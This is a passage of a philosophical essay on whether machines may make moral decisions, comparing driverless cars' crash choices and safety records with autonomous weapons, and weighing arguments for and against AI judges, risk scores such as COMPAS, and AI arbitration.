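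Dombrovszki also answers the objection that autonomous weapons make lethal decisions more often than self-driving cars. Just-war theory permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, Dombrovszki argues, so only accidental killings of civilians should count, and the two technologies differ only slightly in how often they cause those. This reply assumes that it isn't wrong for a machine to kill a legitimate target, which critics of autonomous weapons deny. Skerker and colleagues, for example, argue that soldiers permit only human enemies to kill them, so an army wrongs every soldier it kills with an autonomous weapon. Their argument doesn't apply to self-driving cars, because pedestrians don't give drivers permission to aim at them.

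Dombrovszki also complains that Purves and colleagues never say how many lethal decisions a machine may make. A pro tanto objection doesn't need such a limit, because it can grow stronger with the number of decisions. A weapon that makes a thousand would then face a much stronger objection than a car that makes one.

Another possible difference between driverless cars and autonomous weapons is consent. Passengers choose to get into a driverless taxi, and they give up little by doing so, since they can't steer a bus either. But a child crossing the road to school hasn't agreed to driverless cars or human drivers, just as civilians near a battlefield haven't agreed to drones or human soldiers. Unlike civilians attacked by a foreign drone, though, the child belongs to the society that makes the rules. Her parents can vote for stricter ones, and she benefits if the cars are safer. The civilians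 have no vote in the country that sent the drone. This is a good reason to be more suspicious of weapons, but it applies equally to an army of human beings.

Driving involves moral choices, although one could say that most of it doesn't. Staying in a lane or stopping at a red light seems more like sorting glass from plastic than like sentencing a prisoner. But a car that leaves cyclists less room in order to avoid oncoming lorries transfers risk from its passengers to the cyclists. The risk is tiny each time, but over millions of journeys some cyclists will die who would otherwise have lived. These choices differ from a soldier's because they are mostly about categories of road user and small probabilities, which makes them easier for people to settle beforehand.

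A last possible difference is that people set a car's rules in advance. The delegation premise would then be false of cars, because people would have made the decisions that matter. *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* takes this view. It denies that cars have any moral agency, calls the word "autonomous" misleading, and concludes that there is little need to teach machines ethics, because people can make most of the ethical choices as they always have. But people also set rules for weapons in advance, as they did for the Harpy when they compiled its library of radars. If advance rules excuse the car, they also count in favour of the Harpy, and in both cases we can ask how far the people who write the rules really make the decisions.

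### Who decides an unavoidable crash

The right-reasons argument applies most clearly to a car that has to choose whom to hit. Scheutz and Malle, who study how people judge machines morally, describe a car that can't stop in time for a pedestrian crossing in front of it. If it brakes, it will probably kill him. If it swerves right, it will bounce off the parked cars and probably kill him anyway. If it swerves into the open space on the left, oncoming cars may not be able to brake, and the collision could be worse than hitting the pedestrian. The decision also has to take into account the person inside the car.

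The car's software compares these paths, and nobody has time to step in. But its programmers decided how much a risk to the pedestrian should count against a risk to the passengers, or chose the examples the software learned this from. The company approved the result and has a commercial reason to favour the passengers, who are its customers. The legislature could have overruled the company or left it alone. Each made part of the decision, and none knew that this pedestrian would be crossing.

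*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) argues that autonomous machines should follow Immanuel Kant's duties of right, which concern justice, rather than his duties of virtue, which concern personal ethics. For Kant, an act is rightful if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a general law. This supports letting public law set the rules that self-driving cars follow. A pedestrian should not be safer in front of one make of car than another because the engineers had different moral opinions, or because the owner chose a selfish setting.

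If a legislature makes the rule, moral agents have decided how cars should treat people in such crashes. This satisfies the role premise if the premise requires only that moral agents choose the policy, but not if a moral agent must consider the particular people in danger. Human drivers often fail that stricter test too, because a person with half a second left swerves or freezes without considering anyone.

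Germany's 2017 ethics commission held that no technical system could replace a responsible driver's judgment in a true dilemma, but it still set limits on what engineers may program. They may program a car to damage property or hurt animals to protect people, but not to select among people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, and said that those who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who don't. But it thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justified.

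The last two ideas are hard to combine. Suppose a car must hit either one pedestrian or two. A car programmed to reduce injuries would steer towards the one, which looks like setting one person off against two others. The commission's position makes more sense if the programming is judged before anyone knows who will be in the road. Like policy G in Simpson and Müller's example, a rule that reduces injuries might then lower the risk to everybody. But by the time the car had to choose, the rule would no longer lower anybody's risk, and the one pedestrian could still complain.

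Engineers also cannot leave dilemmas unprogrammed. If they add no special rule, the car will probably brake and stay in its lane, and that also determines who gets hurt. The commission was right that no rule for such cases will be beyond moral criticism. But the car will follow some rule regardless, so it seems better for someone to have thought about it.

In 2021 Germany passed a law allowing driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above everything else. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The law adopted the commission's ban on choosing by age or sex, but it doesn't say whether the system may consider the number of people on each side. It also requires that a person be able to switch the vehicle off remotely, though that person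 could not act in the last second before a crash.

Critics think the discussion misdescribes driving. *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* calls it a "grievous error" to draw on extreme outlier cases. In the usual dilemma, it is certain who will die on each path. In Scheutz and Malle's more realistic version, it is uncertain whether the oncoming cars will brake. A car that could see far enough ahead to identify its possible victims could often have slowed down before it had to choose.

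The crash records support these critics. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes of driverless cars run by Waymo, a taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. They counted 64 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were probably or possibly serious enough to report to the police. The Waymo car was standing still before the impact in 28 of these, and they judged that it was not the main cause in 54. They also mention the two crashes that did most to damage public confidence in driverless cars, neither of which is known for a choice between victims. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

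A fleet that drives millions of miles a week can still encounter rare cases. The critics' point works better as advice about where to look for the moral decisions. A company would do more for pedestrians by making its cars slow down near schools than by spending a year debating whether to hit one pedestrian or two.

### Crash rates with and without a driver

The safety case for driverless cars depends on how often they crash. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver up to the end of January 2025. It compares them with human drivers of the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places. The Waymo cars had significantly lower rates of crashes that caused any reported injury, set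 off an airbag or were suspected of causing serious injury. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions was 96 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 87 to 99. None of the eleven types of crash examined was significantly more common among the Waymo cars.

Waymo's own researchers did the earlier study, using mileage that Waymo supplied. Teoh and his co-authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Their paper is a preprint submitted to a journal. They compared about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with about 222 billion miles by human drivers, leaving out motorways. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its crash rate ranged from 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix to slightly higher in Austin,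 where Waymo had only two crashes. The two studies' results are not independent, because both took the mileage from Waymo and most of these miles also appear in the earlier study.

Until the federal rules changed in June 2025, companies had to report even very small collisions that people would never mention to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes go unreported. The researchers therefore read each account and made a subjective judgment about whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They also compared Waymo with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones, which is an easier standard to beat than a sober and attentive driver.

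Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, but 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues accept that this is a statistical bias, though empty cars may also be a real benefit unless they add to traffic.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure, and the data can't yet show how many lives the cars save. None of the Waymo crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over 50 million miles, so cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of recording none.

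According to EVwire, a trade publication, Waymo's own later figures cover more miles, 220 million up to March 2026, and show 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. That is 45 fewer, which implies about three such crashes instead of an expected 48. These figures come from the company rather than a peer-reviewed study, but the difference is too large for chance to explain.

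Average risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises, which was Simpson and Müller's worry about policy F. The IIHS researchers found a rate of crashes with cyclists 19 per cent above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the true rate could be anything from 62 per cent lower than the human rate to well over three times as high. Kusano and colleagues found significantly fewer injury crashes involving cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists, and Waymo itself now reports 86 per cent fewer for cyclists. The evidence so far suggests that Waymo's cars, at least, are not making passengers safer by putting cyclists at greater risk.

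Companies other than Waymo don't publish enough mileage data for researchers to calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing what share of each company's crashes are of each type. That can show whether an unusual share of a company's crashes happen at junctions, but not whether its cars crash often. A good record for Waymo is therefore no evidence that its competitors' cars are safe.

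### How heavy the objection would have to be

Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, and that automated cars would kill 400. A pro tanto objection to letting machines make decisions that can kill is a reason against the cars that other reasons can outweigh. It justifies banning the cars only if it outweighs the 600 lives they would save each year.

If the objection is to the whole arrangement, however many people die, then avoiding that arrangement must matter more than preventing 600 deaths a year. If the objection applies to each death, let *m* be the number of deaths caused by human drivers that are as bad as one death caused by a machine. The objection rules out the cars only if 400 × *m* is more than 1,000, so *m* must be more than 2.5. This threshold rises as the cars get safer.

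| Deaths a year with automated cars | Lives saved | Multiplier needed to forbid them |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | more than 1.1 |
| 600 | 400 | more than 1.7 |
| 400 | 600 | more than 2.5 |
| 100 | 900 | more than 10 |

A multiplier of 2.5 is hard to defend to the people whose lives are at stake, because it means that a government should let two people die in crashes caused by human drivers to prevent one death caused by a self-driving car.

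The required weight rises much more if the objection covers only true dilemmas, as the German commission's does. Suppose that 4 of the 400 deaths come from a choice between victims. The other 396 count normally, so the objection rules out the cars only if 396 + 4 × *m* is more than 1,000, which means each of the four deaths must count as more than 151 ordinary deaths. Someone who thinks machines should not choose between victims therefore has little reason to keep the cars off the road, though they do have a reason to argue about how to program them.

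The same method gives a different answer for weapons. The commander described earlier can use soldiers, who would kill forty civilians by mistake, or autonomous weapons, which would kill twenty-five. If only civilian deaths count, the weapons are forbidden when *m* is more than 1.6. Someone who thinks a death caused by a machine is twice as bad as one caused by a human would therefore reject these weapons but accept the cars that kill 400, without applying a double standard.

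The gap widens if the objection also covers the deaths of enemy soldiers. Suppose that either force would kill 100 of them. The soldiers would then kill 140 people in all and the weapons 125, so a multiplier of just over 1.12 is enough to forbid the weapons. A weapon's purpose matters here because most of the people it kills are people it was meant to kill. If each of those deaths carries some extra weight, the total may outweigh the fifteen civilian lives saved. Dombrovszki, who thinks only the civilians should count, would keep the threshold at 1.6.

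These sums treat deaths as interchangeable, which many people would dispute. If the automated cars killed fewer people overall but more cyclists, the cyclists could object without claiming that machines are special. Anyone with an absolute objection will refuse to name a multiplier. For everyone else, the answer depends on how many people would die under each option. Researchers can begin to estimate this for cars from crash reports and mileage, but there is no comparable public record for autonomous weapons.

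## Judges and sentencing

Researchers can't count a court's wrong sentences the way they count the people a fleet of cars has killed, because people disagree about what the right sentences would have been. It is also harder to say what a judge's decision consists of, since a court does several jobs in one case, and the role premise may be true of only some of them.

### Five jobs in one case

Suppose a man keeps a spare key for his elderly neighbour. The neighbour finds £900 missing from his desk, and the police charge the man with theft. The man says the money was a loan.

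A court first has to find out what happened. People want the truth here, so a machine that found it more often than judges do would be better at the job whether or not it was a moral agent. Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, suggests testing AI fact-finders on cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because irrefutable evidence came to light later. People still have to decide how sure a court must be before it convicts, which is a moral question, but they can do so in advance.

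Next, the court applies any rule whose meaning is settled. If thefts of more than £500 carry a higher maximum sentence, the court only has to compare two numbers. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, would let a computer do this. She distinguishes original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, from derivative ones, such as a referee's, which put somebody else's decision into effect. She argues that only moral agents should make original decisions, because somebody must be responsible for them. She counts judges' decisions as derivative, so her version of the role premise seems to allow machines to act as judges.

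But judges also interpret unclear rules. Suppose the law doubles the sentence for theft "in breach of a position of trust", and no court has ruled on whether a neighbour with a key holds such a position. Whoever decides this makes a little new law, so the decision is partly original. Alrawashdeh accepts that many decisions are mixed in this way. MacIntosh's idea of letting a machine pick a defensible reading at random would be as hard to justify to the man being sentenced as to the families of people killed in an air strike.

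The fourth job is to use discretion in choosing a sentence, since the man took the money to pay for his daughter's funeral and the law allows anything from a fine to two years in prison. Lastly, the court condemns the theft in the community's name, telling him, his neighbour and everyone else how wrong it was.

The legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman draw a similar line between "codified justice" and "equitable justice". According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, codified justice applies standard procedures to a set of facts, while equitable justice has judges use discretion in individual cases. A parking fine is almost entirely codified, but sentencing the neighbour also involves discretion, and most of the arguments for human judges concern the parts of his case that no lawmaker settled beforehand.

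### Standing in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect machines eventually to make fewer disastrous mistakes than people, so they defend human judgment on grounds of democratic equality rather than accuracy. They argue that people who make decisions in a democracy should be vulnerable to the effects of such decisions themselves, so that judge and judged could in some meaningful sense swap places. They call this *role-reversibility*, and add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror who convicts someone of theft could later face the same charge before another jury.

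The argument explains why it would be objectionable for nobles to judge commoners under laws that did not bind the nobles. Its implications for ordinary courts are less clear. A judge who orders a foreigner's deportation is usually a citizen, whom no court could deport. If role reversal requires that she could really be in the foreigner's position, many human judges do not meet the requirement. If it is enough that she might have been born abroad, her ability to imagine his position seems to be what matters.

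The role-reversal requirement also doesn't single out moral agents. A machine that met every condition for moral agency would still fail it if no court could imprison or fine the machine, because it could not change places with the defendant. A psychopath on a jury would meet the requirement because he can be sent to prison, even though he isn't morally responsible for what he does on Fischer and Ravizza's account. The argument therefore supports a different role premise, that only those who are subject to the law may judge others by it.

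Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is valuable because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. Role reversal may be necessary only while judges are human. For example, if its purpose is to stop officials from imposing burdens they will never bear, it might be enough that the legislators who adopted an AI judge could be judged by it themselves. A defender of role reversal could answer that equality between the judge and the person being judged matters in itself, but would then have to explain why the deportation hearing is acceptable.

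In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that a judge who could have been the defendant is readier to show mercy, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. A program trained on past sentences could learn to be lenient, for example by giving shorter terms to people who steal to pay for a funeral, if judges had done so. This would not be mercy if mercy requires someone who could justly have imposed the full sentence and chose not to, but the man with the £900 might not mind if he still got the shorter sentence. The objection is stronger if he has a reason for leniency that no earlier defendant had, because the program might then not shorten his sentence, but this is the worry about codifiability again, which concerns results.

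### Someone to answer and someone to condemn

Another argument is that whoever sends a person to prison owes him an explanation. In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, the law professor Eric Posner said that AI systems can't reliably give one, because their legal arguments may not be what led to the decision. He sees a similar gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they make them.

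Juries are a harder case for this argument, because jurors in England and the United States normally give no reasons for their verdicts and can't be made to. They are the best example of role reversal but among the worst of answerability, so anyone who relies on both arguments has to say which matters more in a jury trial. A defender of juries can reply that the court as a whole still answers to the defendant, since the judge explains the law in public and an appeal court can overturn the verdict. But an AI judge could also work under a human appeal court. If that is enough for answerability, a person must be able to reconsider the decision but doesn't have to make it in the first place.

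Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a valid judgment needs a proper rationale, which a correct prediction doesn't supply. Suppose a program could accurately predict that a good judge would sentence a man to eighteen months. The program would base its prediction on things like patterns of wording in legal texts, which are not reasons to imprison anyone. Engineers could add a second program to write reasons, but those reasons would have played no part in determining the sentence.

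The argument about condemnation starts from the difference between a punishment and a penalty. A parking ticket is a penalty, and hardly anyone feels disgraced by it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment, unlike a penalty, also expresses the community's condemnation. A machine that doesn't disapprove of anything seems unable to condemn theft.

A judge speaks for the state, so her sentence condemns a cannabis dealer even if she privately thinks cannabis should be legal. Similarly, a war memorial honours the dead because the people who put it up do. But those people also chose the words. The length of a sentence indicates how wrong the crime was. If a program set the sentence for a theft at eighteen months and no one considered whether the theft deserved that, the community would have announced a moral opinion that none of its members had formed. A table of fixed sentences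 would avoid this, since the legislators formed the opinion when they wrote the table. So condemnation gives a reason for a moral agent to decide how severe the sentence should be, but much less reason for one to read it out.

### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that a defendant loses something even if a machine gives the same sentence a good judge would have given. She says someone must "bear the moral weight" of the decision, meaning that a person must endorse the judgment for this particular defendant, knowing what it will do to his life. She separates this from the responsibility gap, which concerns errors and bad outcomes, because someone must bear the weight even when the sentence is correct.

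Susienka distinguishes judges, doctors and fellow citizens from soldiers and drivers. A judge usually has time to think, and the role carries duties towards the people in the courtroom. The defendant is owed *recognition respect*, which people are due simply as human moral agents. To receive it, he has to be seen by someone who takes him seriously as an equal. A machine that treated every defendant identically would treat them as equals in one sense, but nobody would have recognised any of them. Susienka admits that AI systems may be agents of a simple kind, but denies that they can take up a responsibility. Even if one could, she adds, it would not stand in the same relation to the defendant as a judge does.

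Part of her complaint is that machines judge people by statistics. She writes that a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case, not a report about people who resemble him in a few respects. She goes too far when she says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, because courts rely on it whenever they accept a DNA match. Her point is stronger against evidence such as a defendant's postcode, which shows what other people did, whereas a DNA match helps to show what he did himself. But a human judge who added a year to his sentence because of his postcode would wrong him in the same way, so this part of her complaint isn't about moral agency.

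Defendants may also receive little recognition now. A judge who takes forty guilty pleas in a morning may not look up at the people entering them. Susienka says that making such a decision ought not to leave us cold, and she could reply that the hurried judge is failing in a duty that a machine doesn't have. That is a reason to give judges more time, but it also means that having a human judge doesn't guarantee the recognition that is supposed to make human judges necessary.

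Suppose that out of 1,000 innocent defendants, human judges would convict 30 and a machine would convict 20. Keeping the human judges would give every defendant a chance of recognition, but it would also send ten more innocent people to prison, and those people might feel that the court had barely recognised them. The difference in accuracy matters less for sentencing, where the facts are settled and no one can identify a comparable group of wronged defendants. A machine could also check convictions for likely errors while a person set the sentence.

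Susienka's second claim is about the people who hand decisions over. She takes from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that people in a democracy need a sense of effective responsibility for their society, and thinks they lose it when they stop making its hard decisions. A judge who has to send the tenth homeless man that month to prison for stealing food can ask whether the law is right. If a machine decided such cases, fewer people would be troubled by them. This is partly a prediction, and it could be wrong, for instance if the machine published figures that embarrassed the legislature into changing the law. Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, chosen by the public, rather than a general ban.

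### Letting the opinions speak for themselves

Volokh thinks we should evaluate a judge's output regardless of how it was produced. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average judges would write opinions on the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would assess them without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. Volokh doesn't require it to match the best judges, because they wouldn't be the ones staffing the court without it.

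Volokh would count the program as successful if the panel members were convinced that it reached the right result, and didn't merely admire the craft of its opinions. He argues that they could hardly call the program bad at judging if it kept persuading them that its judgments were correct. He would introduce such programs in stages, first having them write drafts for human judges, then promoting them when judges almost never had to change the drafts, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work once it makes her a partner.

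Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, had objected that judges have to follow rules, and that following a rule means belonging to the social life that gives the rule its point and treating it as binding. Volokh answers with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal works through the rules of law one by one. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If a panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby and not worry about whether it was "really" following rules. He likewise treats a judge's oath as a means of getting fair and sound decisions.

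A persuasive opinion can still be wrong. Suppose Volokh's program could write an opinion convicting a defendant that persuaded eight out of ten experts, and one acquitting him that persuaded seven out of ten who had not read the first. The program is meant to choose the result it can support most persuasively, so it would convict. But the first opinion might have persuaded more experts only because suspicion is more interesting to read about than doubt. The experts could guard against this by reading both opinions before voting. Volokh admits that evaluators have their own biases, but says that people also have to rely on fallible impressions when they choose human judges.

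The test is also of little use for assessing discretion. Experts might be fully persuaded by an opinion that gave the man six months and, on another day, by one that gave him twelve. Volokh offers persuasion as a test of judgments about law and about applying law to facts, and it works best for those judgments. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions whether rulings and their justifications are the only outputs of a court that matter. A court might also, for example, give a victim the experience of being heard by someone in authority.

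No contest could settle Volokh and Susienka's disagreement about why a judge's sense of responsibility matters. He thinks it is a tool for producing good decisions and should be dropped when there is a better tool, while she thinks it is part of what the defendant is owed.

### A formalist machine

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with real judges. They repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The original researchers had created four versions of the case by varying whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Posner and Saran gave all four versions to GPT-4o.

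Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy didn't. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried different prompts but failed to make the model decide more like a judge, and concluded that it was "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

The 31 judges were split among four versions, about eight to each, so the experiment gives at best a rough idea of how judges behave. It also doesn't show whether the judges or the model decided better. If the law makes a defendant's character irrelevant to his appeal, the judges were wrong and the model was right. In a second experiment, about which state's or country's law should govern a dispute, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules without error. But some legal rules are flexible standards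 that leave judges room for discretion, so it is harsh to count every departure from a rule as an error. Commenting on the students, Posner asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

In the neighbour's case, this suggests that a machine would be good at comparing £900 with £500 but might fail to take the funeral into account. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) says that AI in the legal system should support human judgment instead of replacing it. The experiments alone don't establish that, since a legislature that wanted sentences to reflect hardship could write hardship into the rules the model applies.

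*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) took the average of several judges' sentences as its benchmark and found that every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The researchers inferred that models, properly prompted, can sentence more accurately than people. They acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but the benchmark also favours any answer near the middle of the judges' range. Suppose five judges give a burglar two, three, four, five and six years. The average is four, and the judges are on average 1.2 years away from it. A model that said four and a half would be only half a year away, but so would a fixed sentence of four and a half years imposed without considering the case. The result is good evidence that models would make sentences more uniform, but it can't show that the average was just. If all five judges were too hard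 on burglars, the model would be too.

Models don't always behave like formalists. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026) had language models play jurors with different profiles in controversial criminal cases. These simulated jurors stuck to early impressions and decided partly by ideology and by affinity with the defendant. The researchers had asked the models to play particular kinds of people, so the results may reflect the models' skill at role-play. The simulation also left out cross-examination and the jury's discussion. Still, a court that told a model to "think like an ordinary juror" might get an ordinary juror's biases as well.

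Human judges set a low standard in some respects. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reviews studies of bias in real courts. More attractive defendants received milder treatment, officials who had just granted one asylum claim were less likely to grant the next, and how trustworthy a murderer's face looked predicted whether he was sentenced to death or to life in prison. The review also lists biases in language models, including a preference for longer answers and for claims that cite an authority. These objections to human judges and to models all concern mistakes, and engineers may be able to correct a model's biases more easily than a country can retrain its judges.

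### Whether a robot court seems fair

People tend to regard human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference that the lawyer and writer David Lat calls the "human-AI fairness gap" in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia measured this gap in two experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology. They described legal proceedings to members of the public and varied whether the judge was a person or an AI, whether the parties got a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision.

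On average, people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than those before a human judge. The gap was much smaller when the AI judge held a hearing and gave an intelligible decision, and in some comparisons people rated a robot court as no less fair than a human one. People preferred human judges more because of beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than because of doubts about whether the judge had understood the person's point of view.

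This is a problem for anyone who cites public opinion in support of Susienka. If people mainly fear that an AI judge will be careless or wrong, their main objection would not apply to a careful and accurate one. However, the people in these experiments were reading about somebody else's case, and they might feel differently if they were on trial themselves.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help courts research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular case. The Act's preamble says that such tools may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The preamble guides interpretation but creates no duty itself. The binding articles require, among other things, that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, understand its limits,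 and disregard or override its output. They also give people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role in it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. Tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, are not classed as high-risk.

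An older EU directive on data protection in criminal justice already forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously harm a person, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. France's data protection statute goes further and provides that no court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may rest on automated processing designed to evaluate aspects of their personality. That rule fits the distinction between jobs quite well, because it covers the judgment of a person but not a calculation of unpaid rent.

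Colombia's Constitutional Court held in 2024 that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning. A judge had asked ChatGPT about an autistic child whose family wanted relief from medical fees, and had included its answers in his ruling. The court found no violation of due process, because he had reached his decision before he consulted the program. China's Supreme People's Court said in a 2022 opinion that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Volokh thinks his own proposal would need constitutional amendments, because he reads the US Constitution as assuming human judges, who take oaths and draw salaries.

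These rules all call for a human being, as the Red Cross does for attacks in war, and none of them mentions moral agents. Courts therefore don't have to decide what moral agency is, and the rules would still exclude a machine that met every philosopher's conditions for it.

### Risk scores and the case of Eric Loomis

Most of the software that affects criminal sentences today supports human decisions. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with taking part in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from their criminal record and answers to questions. It rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced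 him to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, because the company kept its method secret and the scores described groups of people instead of him. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It said judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. The court also required future reports to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some researchers had asked whether the program wrongly rates more minority defendants as high risk. The sentencing judge had said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the scores, and the court accepted this.

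The ruling is meant to keep the decision with the judge, which would make the delegation premise false. It is hard to apply because the court also allowed judges to use the scores in assessing whether an offender can live safely in the community, and an offender who can't will probably go to prison. A score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and it will then sometimes be the reason a person spends longer in prison. The same is true of a probation officer's report, but a lawyer can ask the officer why she thinks the offender is dangerous.

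Susienka says that COMPAS was never meant to work alone but in practice often has. She also says that it raises more false alarms about black defendants and misses more reoffenders among white ones. (The company disputes many of the criticisms, and whether the tool is fair depends largely on which definition of fairness one uses.) She doubts that human sign-off would solve the problem. If a judge releases someone with a high score and he kills a shopkeeper, she will have to explain why she ignored the computer, whereas no one is likely to question her for following the score. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

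Whether a moral agent decided the sentence therefore depends on how the judge used the score, which the court record may not show. A stricter rule could require judges to write down a provisional sentence and their reasons before they see the score. They could still change the sentence afterwards, but they would have to explain why, and an appeal court could see what difference the program had made.

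### Reports of AI judges

In 2019, newspapers around the world reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims. In 2022, its justice ministry denied that it was developing any AI to replace human judges and said it wanted to automate some procedural steps. Stories about AI judges in China mostly concern courts that use software to handle filings, suggest similar cases or draft documents, and the 2022 opinion reserves rulings for people.

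Judges do consult language models. Avery (2026) recalls that Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal drew international attention in 2023 by describing how he had used ChatGPT to help write a judgment, asking it to summarize an area of law he already knew. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most American federal judges now use AI tools in some capacity. In one of the best-known examples, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked language models whether installing a ground-level trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Their answers did not determine the outcome of the case, and he published what he had done.

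Judge Newsom used language models to interpret an unclear term. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the idea that a model's answer is objective evidence of what a legal text means to ordinary people. The judge still chooses the question, and a different wording may produce a different answer. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, worry about uncritical reliance on AI and argue that the design of the interface affects how carefully a judge treats the model's answers.

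*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ambitious use, in which a model contributes to the judicial opinion while the human judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. This arrangement would satisfy the role premise if the judge tested the draft against her own view of the case, but it would hardly do so if she signed forty drafts a day without changing any.

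### Agreeing to an AI arbitrator

An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whose ruling the parties agree to accept. Volokh expected people to try AI judging first in arbitration, since many businesses care more about time and money than about human empathy. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) makes the commercial case for automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, heads the American Arbitration Association, which has built such a system. Feiner, in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, connects her present work with her years of correcting lower courts that had overlooked evidence. The association introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties submit on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the award, so this too is closer to decision support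 than to an AI judge.

Consent answers several of the objections to AI judges. A builder and a supplier who disagree about who should pay for cracked tiles may agree to toss a coin, and neither can then complain that the coin failed to recognise him as a person. They may likewise agree to let an AI system decide, and they can test it on old disputes before they sign. Their dispute also involves no condemnation and little need for mercy.

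Consent to an AI arbitrator has to be real. A tenant who accepts one on page 31 of a lease, because every landlord in the city uses the same form, has given only weak consent. Volokh suggests that consumer groups and businesses could jointly approve an arbitrator after testing it on an agreed set of cases, which would protect the tenant better than her signature does. The EU's AI Act also gives some protection by treating AI systems used this way in alternative dispute resolution as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

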